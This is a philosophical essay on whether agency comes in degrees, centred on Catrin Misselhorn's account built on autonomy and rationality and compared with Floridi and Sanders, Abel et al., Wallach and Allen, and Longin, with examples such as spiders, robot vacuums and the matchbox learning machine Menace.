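# Agency as a matter of degree: rationality, autonomy and what counts as an agent

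## What philosophers mean by an agent

In philosophy, an agent is something that can act, not just something that things happen to. Agency is the capacity to act, or the exercise of that capacity. A person who posts a letter is an agent, unlike the letter. Philosophers disagree about many cases in between, such as spiders, dogs, companies and computer programs. Some think a single requirement separates agents from everything else. Others think agency is a matter of degree and that the degree depends on more than one capacity. Two common candidates are rationality, roughly the capacity to act for reasons, and autonomy, roughly the capacity to initiate one's own behaviour.

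The word "agent" has a broader meaning in ordinary use than in most philosophy. Cyanide is a toxic agent, and fire acts on the log it burns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, agency in this very broad sense is virtually everywhere, because things that stand in causal relations act on one another. A few philosophers start from the broad sense. One is John Hyman, discussed in Bianchi's *On Action and Integration* (2025), who holds that to act is simply to cause a change. Most want a notion that distinguishes living things from fire. In the encyclopedia's current *Action* entry, the examples are ants working on their nest and a cat hunting a bird, which are both active in a way that no fire is.

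### Doing something and having something happen

When a spider walks across a table, it controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have a purpose for the spider, which is to take it from one place to another. If somebody tilts the table and the spider slides, it moves too, but it has not done anything. The walking spider comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry uses it as an example of action in a fairly weak sense.

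Human lives contain the same contrast. When a gust of wind knocks a woman over and she gets up again, the fall happens to her, but getting up is something she does. Grammar is a poor guide to the difference, since "she sneezed" and "she blushed" have active verbs although she was probably passive. Being an agent also does not make her the agent of every movement of her body. If someone else lifts her arm, she still has the capacity to act, but she does not play the role of agent in that movement, as Ferrero (2022) explains in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*.

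Bianchi thinks philosophers usually conflate the contrast between acting and undergoing with the contrast between what a whole does and what its parts do. When a drop of acid burns a person's skin, the change happens to her. When her bone marrow makes blood cells, the change happens in her, but a part of her is making the cells and she is not. An account of agency has to draw both distinctions. The second is easy to overlook in the case of a person, but hard to avoid in the case of a company, because its parts are people with their own aims.

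### The standard theory of action

The most influential account of what makes a movement an action has roots in David Hume's work, and Donald Davidson gave it its modern form. On this standard theory, an action is behaviour that the agent's beliefs and pro-attitudes cause and explain. A pro-attitude is a desire or any other state in favour of bringing something about.

Suppose a woman walks to the library because she wants to read Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. The desire supplies an end, the belief connects the walk to that end, and together they make sense of the walk and cause it. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection that opens with his 1963 paper on the subject, calls such a pair a primary reason. The desire is a pro-attitude, a category in which he also includes urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices and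 passing fancies. The agent need not approve of what she wants. Davidson remarks that a man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and finally give in to it without ever believing it was worth doing.

Davidson holds that a reason must be a cause because a person can have a reason for an action without acting on it. Suppose the woman also wants to get out of the cold and knows that the library has heating. That pair of desire and belief would justify the walk equally well, but she may have gone only for the novel. Since both pairs make the walk intelligible, intelligibility alone cannot settle which of them was her reason. For Davidson, her reason is the pair that caused her to go. Philosophers who reject causal explanations of action need another account of "because" in "she went because she wanted the book", and they are still trying to supply one.

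The theory also covers things people do by accident. In Davidson's best-known case, a man flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. Alerting the prowler is something the man did, because the same event was intentional when described as flipping the switch.

Beliefs and desires don't settle which desire a person acts on, however, and Michael Bratman's work on intention fills this gap. People want many things at once and act on few of them. Someone may want clean teeth, know that this takes a visit to the dentist, and still stay at home for months. The woman who wants to go to the library may equally want to swim that afternoon and believe that the pool is open. She then has a desire and a matching belief for each option, but time for only one. An intention selects which desire takes effect, and it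 usually brings a plan of action with it. Davidson came to accept much of this. He had once expected intending to be easy to explain in terms of acting with an intention, but he later wrote that he had been wrong and that intending seemed the more basic notion.

A more persistent problem is that beliefs and desires can cause the right movement in the wrong way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His belief and desire caused the movement, and the movement brought about what he wanted, but he did not let go intentionally. Defenders of the theory therefore require causation "in the right way" and have spent decades trying to say what that means. Frankfurt argued that it is a mistake to look at what comes before the movement, because what matters is whether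 the agent guides it while it is happening. The climber lacks the control over his slipping hands that the spider has over its legs.

### Does the spider refute the theory?

Frankfurt used the spider to argue that no account of action can rest on faculties that spiders lack. The teaching page *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* sets out the reasoning. The contrast between actions and mere happenings is the same in the lives of spiders and humans. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in their case, and therefore cannot explain it in the human case either.

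The conclusion follows from the premises. A critic could credit spiders with simple intentions, but the argument depends most on the premise that the two contrasts are the same. A defender of the standard theory can grant that the spider and the woman are both active but deny that both need the same explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a modest version of the theory along these lines, which explains intentional agency and leaves room for more basic kinds. This seems a good reply, but it means the standard theory explains only one prominent kind of agency, not agency as such. And if there are two kinds, there may well be more. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action already distinguishes four levels: unconscious or involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human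 beings.

Computer scientists mostly use "agent" differently, to mean, broadly, anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat qualifies, as does a program that reads incoming messages and sorts them. An engineer who calls such a program an agent is not claiming that it wants anything, so a philosopher who follows Davidson and withholds the word need not be contradicting the engineer. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, objects that neither usage draws useful distinctions. He argues that the narrow sense excludes every artificial system and the broad sense includes them all, so neither distinguishes a robot vacuum cleaner from a far more versatile machine.

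Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent in the narrow sense. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would exclude dogs as well as machines. Many computers would qualify under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

### Autonomy and rationality

People who grade agency usually do so by autonomy and rationality, and both words have several meanings.

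*Operational autonomy* means operating without outside intervention or direct control. A robot vacuum cleaner has it while its owner is at work, and so does a clockwork toy until its spring runs down. We therefore learn little about where a system's behaviour comes from by knowing that it has this kind of autonomy.

*Self-origination* means being the source of one's own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the idea to Aristotle, who described behaviour as movement with its origin in the mover. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. Supporters of the standard theory say that an action originates with the agent when her own beliefs, desires or intentions cause it. Their opponents hold that an agent can start something spontaneously, for no reason and without a prior intention, and that no chain of mental causes captures this power. Kieran Setiya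 doubts that an agent must start the movement, since guiding it may be enough. Ferrero similarly thinks that someone who lets the wind fill her sails is acting as long as she watches the course and is ready to correct it.

*Kantian autonomy* requires much more. A person has it if she sets her own ends and binds herself by moral laws she gives herself.

An agent can have one of these kinds of autonomy without having the others. A soldier under close orders has little operational autonomy, but he can still judge an order to be wrong and refuse it, which is an exercise of autonomy in Kant's sense. A dog that gets up and trots to the door is plausibly the source of its own movement, though nobody supposes that it has legislated for itself. When someone calls a machine autonomous, it is therefore useful to ask in which sense, because evidence that it runs unsupervised is not evidence that it originates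 anything.

Rationality varies in a similar way. When the woman finds the library shut and tries a bookshop instead, she is *choosing suitable means*, which requires only a goal and some way of telling which behaviour serves it. When she hears on the way that a friend has had an accident and turns back, she is *responding to reasons*, because the news bears on what she should do but doesn't give her a better way to get the novel. When she later wonders, three hundred pages in, whether finishing the book is a good use of her winter, she is *reflecting on ends*. Frankfurt used a related capacity to distinguish persons from other agents. Persons have desires about their desires, so the woman may want her wish to finish the novel to move her, or she may want to be free of it.

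Ferrero's example of a dog that chases someone shows that an animal can respond to reasons without reflecting on them. The dog may have a reason for the chase, but it is not aware of the reason as a reason, so there is no point in asking it for a justification. Human beings can ask one another to justify not only their means but also their ends.

The standard theory requires little of a reason for action. The man who drinks the paint acts for a reason in Davidson's sense, because he has an urge to drink it and believes that what he is doing will satisfy that urge. Davidson concedes that a reason of this sort justifies an action only in a "somewhat anaemic" sense. Anyone who uses acting for reasons as the criterion for agency therefore has to say whether this kind of reason is enough.

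### Degrees, dimensions and thresholds

The claim that agency comes in degrees is also easy to misread. In a language exam, for comparison, vocabulary and pronunciation are *dimensions*, respects in which one speaker can be better or worse than another. The size of a learner's vocabulary is a matter of *degree*. The pass mark is a *threshold*, a minimum below which a candidate fails however close she came.

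Systems are easy to rank by agency on one dimension, but harder to rank on both rationality and autonomy. If one system is at least as rational and at least as autonomous as another, and exceeds it on one of the two, it has more agency by any sensible measure. But a chess program may choose means to its goal better than any dog does, while the dog is arguably the source of its behaviour to a much greater extent. Unless someone decides how much each dimension counts, the two cannot be ranked.

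Agency can come in degrees and still have a threshold, just as an exam can have a pass mark and award grades above it. A philosopher may hold that a hammer has no agency and that spiders, dogs and people have increasing amounts. The dispute is over where the minimum lies and whether all agency above it is of the same kind. Ferrero asks whether richer forms of agency merely add capacities to simpler ones or transform them. If reflection is an addition, a person has a dog's capacities and more, and a common scale looks reasonable. If reflection changes how a person perceives, wants and moves, even her simplest actions may differ in kind from the dog's, and placing both on one scale could mislead.

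A spider is hard to classify because it acts but has almost nothing of what Davidson or Kant thought important about acting. Does a single line separate agents from everything else, or does agency come in many grades, with the spider's among the lowest?

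## Misselhorn's two-dimensional account of agency

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher at the University of Göttingen, thinks an agent is the source of its own behaviour and acts for reasons. She thinks both capacities come in degrees, so agency does too. She counts people, various animals, group agents and some machines as agents.

Misselhorn developed the view for machine ethics, which studies whether machines can make moral decisions and whether anyone should build machines that do. Before asking whether a machine can act morally, she has to settle whether it can act at all. Limiting action to people would rule out machines from the start, while counting anything that has effects as acting would trivially include them, along with substances such as cyanide.

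Misselhorn developed the account over about ten years, in a 2013 chapter on robots as moral agents, a 2015 introduction to a volume on collective agency, a 2018 German book on machine ethics and a 2022 chapter on artificial moral agents. The latest statement is an essay in the journal *Existenz*, published in February 2024 in an issue dated spring 2022. Over the years she renamed both capacities, and one became easier to satisfy.

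### Interactivity

The weakest condition, which Misselhorn calls interactivity in *Artificial Moral Agents*, is that an agent and its environment must be able to act on each other. It comes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders.

Misselhorn treats interactivity as necessary for agency but not sufficient, presumably because things that are not agents can also interact. A spider interacts with its web by pulling on the threads and turning when the web trembles. A cliff also interacts with the sea, breaking the waves as they wear it down, but neither the cliff nor the sea is doing anything in the sense that the spider is. Misselhorn adds that an agent's interactions involve a certain amount of autonomy and intelligence, though she does not say how much.

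### Being the source of one's own behaviour

In *Roboterethik*, the philosopher Janina Loh summarises an early version of Misselhorn's account, in which autonomy requires *Selbst-Veranlassung*, roughly "self-origination". According to Loh, Misselhorn requires that internal factors determine what the system does and that the system have some control over those factors. This is stricter than the view of some philosophers, who call a system autonomous as long as nothing outside compels or directly controls it.

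The condition requires both an internal cause and control, as Davidson's climber illustrates. His grip slips because his own wish to be rid of the other man has unnerved him, so the cause is internal. If an internal cause were enough, he would be the source of the slip just as he is the source of his next deliberate handhold. He is not, because he has no control over how the wish affects his hands.

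Self-origination in this sense is a form of determination. Misselhorn makes the same point in a 2018 article in APuZ, a journal published by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Some philosophers have held that an agent is the source of an action only if the agent started it without any prior cause, an idea known as agent causation. Misselhorn considers this idea metaphysically demanding and contested, and sees no need to accept it.

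In her *Existenz* essay, *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn (2022) argues against requiring that an agent's actions be undetermined by the laws of nature. She does not think people would cease to be agents if those laws fixed everything they do. Gaps in the laws would not help, because chance would fill them, and a movement that happens by chance seems no more the agent's own than one with a cause.

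A defender of agent causation will say that this leaves out the possibility that the agent herself, rather than chance or an earlier event, starts the action. Misselhorn does not refute that. But anyone who requires this power for agency has to show that people have it before counting even them as agents, so it seems reasonable not to base an account of agency in spiders and robots on it.

Control comes in degrees, so self-origination does too. Someone who notices that she is about to answer in anger, and waits, has more control over what moves her than a spider does. Loh adds that on this view it matters little whether an agent got its reasons through upbringing or programming. She even suggests, with some exaggeration, that one could regard programming as a hard form of upbringing and upbringing as a very soft form of programming. Critics who think a machine's designer is the real source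 of its actions would disagree.

By 2018 Misselhorn had a more practical test for the simplest form of self-origination. In the APuZ article she describes self-origination as being the "selbstursprüngliche Quelle des eigenen Tuns", the self-originating source of what one does. A system has a simple form of it if it interacts with its environment, adapts to changing conditions and can start an activity without direct human intervention. Machines can pass this test, especially if a computer controls them. The program sets out how the machine is to behave, but the machine operates in the particular case without human intervention.

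### Acting for reasons

Misselhorn's second dimension in the same article is the capacity to be guided by reasons. She links this capacity closely to information processing and explains reasons through the standard theory, including the version that adds intentions to beliefs and desires.

Misselhorn argues that a machine can act for reasons in a functional sense if it has states that play the roles of beliefs, desires and intentions. Some programs use what engineers call the belief-desire-intention model, which has separate symbolic representations for each of the three. Misselhorn later calls such states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Whether they are enough for acting for a reason is a separate dispute.

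One of Misselhorn's examples is a machine that represents a patient's autonomy as something to be protected. Suppose such a care robot keeps reminding a man to take his tablets after he has clearly refused them. If it stops because it registers that the reminders conflict with his right to decide, it is acting for a reason in her functional sense. Its representation of the value functions as a pro-attitude, and its assessment of the situation functions as a belief.

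This is still far from the top of the scale. Misselhorn points out that people, unlike the artificial systems of the time, can reflect on the values behind their decisions, justify them and change them on their own initiative. The care robot can take the man's refusal into account, but it can't question whether his right to decide should matter so much.

### How the labels changed

In the 2022 chapter, Misselhorn calls the two dimensions autonomy and intelligence, and says that they can vary "in degree and type". To illustrate the view, she quotes a definition from computing in which an agent is capable of "autonomous execution" and "domain-oriented reasoning". Autonomous execution means that a system acts in a specific situation without a human operating or directly controlling it, even though somebody programmed it. Domain-oriented reasoning is reasoning about a particular field, such as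 chess or patient care.

| Text | First dimension | What it takes to have some of it | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, in Loh's summary | Self-origination | Internal factors determine the behaviour, and the agent has some control over them | Acting for reasons |
| 2018 article in APuZ | Being the self-originating source of one's doings | Interacting, adapting, and starting an activity without direct human intervention | Being guided by reasons |
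| 2022 chapter by Misselhorn | Autonomy, or autonomous execution | No human being operates or directly controls the system in the situation | Intelligence, or domain-oriented reasoning |
| *Existenz* essay by Misselhorn | Autonomy | Operating independently of external intervention | Intelligence |

The second dimension has changed less than its names suggest. In the 2022 chapter, Misselhorn moves directly from domain-oriented reasoning to the standard theory of reasons, and treats acting for moral reasons as reasoning about a special domain.

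However, the word "intelligence" is ambiguous. Misselhorn (2018) argues in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (Basic Questions of Machine Ethics) that whether solving a problem counts as intelligent depends on how the solution is reached. Her example is noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games. A programmer can easily have a computer generate them all, mark the winning ones and read the best move off the list. She thinks most people would not call that intelligent. They would be more impressed by a program that worked out the rules from watching games, found a good reply to an unfamiliar position or could learn other board games.

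In the *Existenz* essay, by contrast, Misselhorn describes a program's behaviour as intelligent because it is suited to reaching the program's objective. The program that reads moves off a list fully meets this criterion. To place a system on the intelligence dimension, we therefore need to know whether success is enough or whether the method counts too. The stricter sense fits a theory of degrees better, since it distinguishes between systems that play equally well. But it also makes learning a mark of intelligence, and the 2022 chapter treats learning as a mark of autonomy, so a system that acquires the ability to learn would move up on both dimensions.

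The change in the first dimension is more serious. If Loh reports the early view correctly, Misselhorn thought that being free of direct outside control was not enough for autonomy. By 2022 she treats it as enough for a basic degree of autonomy. In the *Existenz* essay she says she means autonomy in a technical sense, not Kant's, but the early version wasn't Kantian either. The dimension began as self-origination and has become operational autonomy, which even a clockwork toy has. It no longer requires the agent to control the factors that determine its behaviour.

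Misselhorn could reply that this is only the lowest degree of autonomy. In the 2022 chapter, she writes that a system has a higher degree of autonomy if its behaviour is more flexible and adaptive, so that it can change its mode of operation or learn. Since she also allows for different types of autonomy, self-origination in the old sense could be one of the more demanding types. This is a fair reading, but greater adaptability still doesn't amount to self-origination, because a system can adapt to new data without having any control over how the data change it.

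Misselhorn also changes the role of adaptivity. In 2018 she includes it in her description of even simple self-origination, while in 2022 it raises a system above the basic level. She remarks in a footnote that her difference with Floridi and Sanders, who make adaptivity a separate condition of agency, may be merely terminological. But the difference is substantive if adaptivity is a requirement. Consider a garden sprinkler on a timer that waters the lawn every evening without supervision, even in the rain. It is not an agent if agents must be adaptive. If adaptivity only adds to an agent's autonomy, however, the sprinkler already has a little autonomy, and only its lack of intelligence can disqualify it.

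### Four grades of agent

In her 2022 chapter, Misselhorn names four kinds of agent: goal-directed agents, intentional agents, agents with higher-order intentionality, and persons. She gives the list in a single sentence as one possible classification and refers to her 2015 introduction, which deals with cooperation. The distinction is useful there because what the members of a group can do together depends on what each member can do. For example, a flock of birds can turn together without any bird having a view about the flock, but people who sign a contract need to understand a good deal about one another.

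*Goal-directed agents* behave in ways that serve a goal. Frankfurt's spider, which Misselhorn places at the low end of action, belongs in this category because we need not suppose that it thinks about where it is going.

*Intentional agents* have beliefs and pro-attitudes. "Intentional" is a technical term here for states that are about something, as the woman's belief is about the library and her desire is about a novel. Agents with such states can go wrong in a new way, because their beliefs may be false or may not fit with the rest of what they think and want. If the woman believes that the library has closed for the day and still sets out to borrow a book there, she is being irrational, whereas a spider that walks in the wrong direction is only unsuccessful.

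Misselhorn thinks norms of some kind apply at almost every level of agency. Even a simple agent is better off if it can adjust to its surroundings. Intentional agents are also subject to the demands of rationality, and self-government as Kantians describe it is more demanding still.

*Agents with higher-order intentionality* have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Suppose the library has only one copy of *Anna Karenina*. To keep another reader from taking it, the woman tells him that the building is closed. She wants him to believe something false, so she has a desire about his beliefs. She can also have such attitudes towards her own beliefs and desires.

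*Persons* are harder to separate from the grade below. Frankfurt's mark of a person, having desires about one's own desires, is already a higher-order attitude, so persons need something more than such attitudes to form a grade of their own. Misselhorn does not define the grade in the chapter, but she describes the high end of human action as involving self-consciousness and free will. Together with what she says in 2018 about reflecting on one's values, this suggests that persons can also examine their aims. The woman at the library would be doing this if she asked herself whether a novel is worth lying for.

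The four grades follow the rationality dimension much more closely than the autonomy dimension. Each step up to higher-order intentionality brings a richer kind of thought, but none obviously requires the agent to be more independent or adaptive. A robot that learns from its mistakes and one that repeats them may both be merely goal-directed agents, although the first has considerably more autonomy. So we need to know a system's level of autonomy as well as its grade to place it on Misselhorn's account.

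The grades also mix differences of degree with differences of type. Intentional agents can differ in degree, for instance in how many considerations they can weigh at once. But serving a goal and representing a goal seem to differ in type, and walking better would not make the spider represent a goal as the woman does. Misselhorn's phrase "in degree and type" allows for both kinds of difference, so her view is compatible with Ferrero's suggestion that richer forms of agency may transform simpler ones.

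### Three vacuum cleaners

Misselhorn illustrates the lower end of the scale with an ordinary vacuum cleaner. It interacts with its surroundings in a thin sense, since it takes in dust and a sock can block it, but somebody has to push it. If it goes under the sofa, that is because its owner thinks there is dust there and wants to remove it. Since the owner's beliefs and desires explain where the machine goes, and it has no states of its own that could do so, it is a tool and not an agent.

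In *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik*, Misselhorn calls a robot vacuum autonomous in a minimal sense, because no human guides it while it cleans. A vacuum that turns through the same angle whenever it hits a chair leg has very little autonomy. It has more by the standard of the 2022 chapter if it changes its route after finding that one corner collects more dust than the others, because it can alter the way it operates.

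The robot also scores modestly on the other dimension. Its movements suit the goal of a clean floor, and information from its sensors affects which movement it makes next. That seems just enough to make it a goal-directed agent.

Looking independent would not be enough for agency. Under the extended version of Misselhorn's definition of a robot in *Responsibility and Robot Ethics* (2019), a robot's behaviour is autonomous or at least appears to be. A vacuum cleaner that somebody secretly steered from the next room could therefore still be a robot. But it would be no more of an agent than the ordinary machine, because the person with the remote control would decide where it went.

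Suppose there is a ladybird on the carpet. The robot could suck it up, drive round it or scare it away. Misselhorn regards this as morally relevant because it raises the question of whether one may kill animals for the sake of a clean floor. A standard robot vacuum can't take that question into account, so if it misses the ladybird, it doesn't do so because the ladybird is alive.

A *robot vacuum with an ethics module* can respond to the difference. Misselhorn refers to a prototype, based on the Roomba, that takes the lives of insects into account. The machine ethicist Oliver Bendel described it in a 2017 paper. The prototype also has an optional "kill button" for spiders.

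The module increases the robot's rationality but not its autonomy. The robot is no freer from supervision than before, but its behaviour now responds to something that previously did not affect it. Its rationality increases because of this sensitivity, not because more ladybirds survive. A robot with brushes too stiff to pick up a beetle would spare just as many, but nobody would credit it with an extra capacity.

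It is less clear that the module gives the robot a moral reason. Many robot vacuums have a sensor that stops them at the top of a staircase. If the module is just a second sensor that stops the robot in front of anything small and red with black spots, then a ladybird merely makes the robot stop, as a staircase does. By the standard of the 2018 article, the robot would be a moral agent in Misselhorn's functional sense only if it had a representation of the value of animal life that works as a pro-attitude, and a state that works as a belief that this value is at risk here. The two designs might behave identically, so we could not tell them apart by watching the robot.

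The kill button shows another of the robot's limits. An owner who presses it changes how the robot treats spiders but not what the robot is capable of. She decides whether spiders matter, and the robot can apply her priority but can't reconsider it. It is therefore far from being a person, however carefully it avoids harming animals.

### Why grades and not a single line

Misselhorn's case for degrees of agency begins with the range of behaviour that we already count as action, from the spider crossing the table to human conduct that involves self-consciousness and free will. If we drew a single line at self-consciousness, the spider's walk would fall into the same category as its slide down a tilted table. A line below the spider would correctly classify its walk as action, but would not distinguish the spider from the woman at the library.

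She also argues from the two capacities themselves. In the APuZ article she says that we have to understand both as graded, because different kinds of agent have them to different extents. If agency consists in these capacities, it is natural to conclude that agency is graded too. But this does not rule out a threshold, because someone can accept everything Misselhorn says about degrees and still hold that agency begins at a certain level of these capacities.

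Misselhorn gives a further reason for grading agency in the *Existenz* essay, where she argues that artificial systems belong between human beings and mere artefacts. She argues from the case of chess programs that, unlike tools, these systems can behave in ways that go beyond what their makers can predict and control, but they lack consciousness, among other things that people have. If we could only call them "agents" or "non-agents", we would have to exaggerate their likeness either to us or to tools. Grading agency allows her to call some machines agents without holding them responsible for what they do.

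Misselhorn even says that machine ethics presupposes a gradual view of agency. This is a weak argument for the view, because a sceptic can agree that it does and conclude that machine ethics rests on a mistake. The better argument is that the grades pick out real differences, such as the one between a robot that can take a ladybird into account and a robot that can't. Those differences exist even if machine ethics is mistaken, and a theory that recognises only agents and non-agents has to describe them in some other way.

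Misselhorn still draws a line between agents and non-agents. She requires "a certain amount" of autonomy and intelligence, and in the 2022 chapter she denies that digital watches and cash machines are really agents. The cash machine is an awkward case for her because it serves customers all night without a human operator and processes information, often checking whether the account allows a withdrawal that day. She excludes it on the grounds that its moral qualities are entirely due to its designers, but one could say the same of a robot vacuum with a factory-made module for sparing ladybirds.

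The conditions from 2018 give Misselhorn a better answer. A cash machine waits for a customer and then follows a fixed sequence, so it hardly adapts to anything and starts nothing by itself. A robot vacuum can start cleaning when nobody is home and adjusts its course to the furniture. If that is the difference between them, freedom from direct human control is not enough for agency, which also requires starting activities and adapting to conditions.

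## Other accounts that grade agency along several dimensions

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) is an early account that divides agency differently from Misselhorn's. It treats adaptability as a basic condition of agency, which Misselhorn no longer did by 2022. Writers since Floridi and Sanders have proposed two, four or five dimensions, partly because they want to grade agency for different purposes.

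### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders think of a system as something that moves between states according to rules. They set three conditions for agency:

- *Interactivity*: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A young dog meets all three. It looks up when its owner whistles, it leaves its basket when nothing around it has changed, and after a few weeks of training it comes when it hears the whistle.

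Whether a system meets Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for agency depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of observable features someone uses to describe the system. Floridi and Sanders imagine three people discussing a vehicle. A collector mentions that it has had only one owner, a mechanic that the engine is not the original, and an economist that spare parts are expensive. All three are right, but each describes the vehicle at a different level. Floridi and Sanders recommend choosing a level before asking whether something is an agent. A level that includes only a system's effects on its surroundings is too coarse to distinguish a person from an earthquake, so they add the three conditions.

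Their best example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built it from matchboxes and beads. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face on its turn. The coloured beads in a box stand for the moves available there, and the operator draws one at random to choose the move. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made from the box used for that move. For example, if a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, a loss after playing red cuts the chance of red from one in two to one in three. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads for the moves Menace made, more for a win than for a draw, and after enough games Menace never loses.

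Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent, so it is interactive. It is also autonomous, because nothing visible determines which move it will choose. But the observer can't tell from one game whether Menace's way of choosing ever changes, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

Over a *tournament*, the observer sees Menace's results improve. Its way of choosing moves must be changing, so it meets all three conditions and is an agent.

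Somebody who can see inside the boxes will disagree, because the improvement they see is just a change in the number of beads under a fixed rule. At this level, Menace is no longer adaptable, so it is not an agent.

Floridi and Sanders' view explains a common disagreement about learning software. A user notices that her email filter is learning her preferences. A programmer who reads the code sees fixed instructions for updating stored numbers. On this view, the two need not disagree about any fact, because they are describing the filter at different levels of abstraction.

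However, one could make the same argument about people. If a scientist could observe every state of a woman's brain that affects how she learns, her learning might also be a fixed rule for updating stored states. At that level she would not be an agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that this is the wrong level for discussing people, since they hold that some levels suit a purpose better than others. But they would then need to explain why a level that includes internal states suits Menace any better than it suits her. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their levels for the opposite purpose, to show differences between human moral agents and computers.

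The three conditions also work more like a checklist than a scale, because at a given level a system either meets them all or is not an agent. None of them corresponds to rationality. Floridi and Sanders could have added goals, but they prefer a level without them because it makes it easier to discuss what groups and organisations do.

### Does every judgement about agency need a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that agency is similarly relative in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and they adopt four conditions for it from earlier work. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to what it senses in pursuit of that goal. They argue that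 applying each condition requires a choice that the system does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

For the *boundary*, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. We can count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, we could draw a learning program's boundary around its random number generator and whole neural network, or around only the last few layers.

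Whether a system is the *source of its actions* depends on which variables we include in our causal model. A wall that collapses under a wrecking ball is clearly not the source of its collapse, since the energy came from the ball, but in other cases a system counts as an agent under one reasonable choice of variables and not under another.

*Goals* are harder still. We could say that a broken thermostat, which sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, has the goal of doing so, or even that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour face a mathematical version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, whatever the system does is optimal, so that reward function fits all possible behaviour. To rule it out, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

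*Adaptivity* raises the same question as Menace. A program that looks up its response to each input in a fixed table is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the table itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that an observer has to choose, not that every choice is equally good. Saying that the rock wants to roll downhill doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from gravity and the slope. But we can use a working thermostat's goal to predict what it will do when somebody opens a window. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as a possible basis for choosing frames, though they leave open which principles are defensible. They also offer no formal proof of their claim.

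Agency can be relative to a frame without coming in degrees. Abel and colleagues treat it as yes-or-no within a frame, though they allow that somebody could develop a graded version. Misselhorn could accept that we need a frame and still say that, within one, a dog has more agency than a spider.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

In *Moral Machines* (2009), which is about moral agency in particular, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen grade technologies by autonomy and ethical sensitivity. According to Yale Scientific, a technology's autonomy is what it has the power to do, and its ethical sensitivity depends on the inputs it can use to make decisions.

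Misselhorn explains their account with four examples. A hammer has neither autonomy nor ethical sensitivity, whether somebody uses it to hit a nail or a person. A child safety lock has no autonomy but a little ethical sensitivity, because its designers built it to protect children. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity. MedEthEx, a computer program for learning medical ethics, has a lot of ethical sensitivity because it deals with moral considerations all the time, but it hardly does anything on its own.

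This account handles the cases of the autopilot and MedEthEx best. On a single scale of moral agency, we would have to rank one above the other or call them equal, and either way we would lose the most useful information about them. To become a moral agent, the autopilot would need to be sensitive to moral considerations, while MedEthEx would need the power to act.

Wallach and Allen also distinguish two kinds of morality in machines. The lock has *operational morality*, which comes entirely from its design. MedEthEx and the autopilot have *functional morality*, the capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them. Misselhorn infers that functional morality does not always involve agency, so a theory of moral agents needs further conditions.

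Ethical sensitivity is close to the part of Misselhorn's rationality dimension that covers moral reasoning. But if we judge it by inputs alone, we face the same problem as with the ladybird sensor. The magazine's example is a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. In a ward for premature babies, it would seem to have some ethical sensitivity, although nothing in it represents the danger that a cold room poses to the babies.

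### Levels between a vacuum cleaner and a person

Longin thinks we need a sense of "agent" between the broad one, which includes every artificial system, and the narrow one, which excludes them all. His conditions for the broad sense are much like those that Abel and colleagues use. Every artificial system meets these conditions because we can tell it apart from its surroundings, it uses energy or computing power to affect its surroundings, and it has an aim, even if only to reduce its errors. The narrow sense requires beliefs and desires whose meaning arises within the system rather than from a programmer or observer, and Longin thinks no system of the time had them.

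His solution is a scale with separate steps, from the broad sense at the bottom to the narrow sense at the top, where each step has stricter criteria than the one below. For a middle step he proposes a *minimal theory of mind*, an idea that psychologists use to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others are doing without a full concept of belief.

Suppose a woman puts her cup in a cupboard and leaves the room, and somebody moves the cup to the sink. A system with a minimal theory of mind links her movements to a goal, such as getting the cup, and keeps track of which objects she has encountered and where. When she comes back, it predicts that she will go to the cupboard, because that is where she last encountered the cup. It can make this prediction without representing her belief as a belief.

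With this step, Longin can separate systems that both extreme definitions lump together. Programs built on the belief-desire-intention model, which Misselhorn mentions as candidates for acting for reasons, do not reach this step. They keep a record of their surroundings, pursue goals and can even cooperate, but Longin says they do so without attributing goals to others. He thinks a hybrid might qualify if it added a component that learns what others are trying to do.

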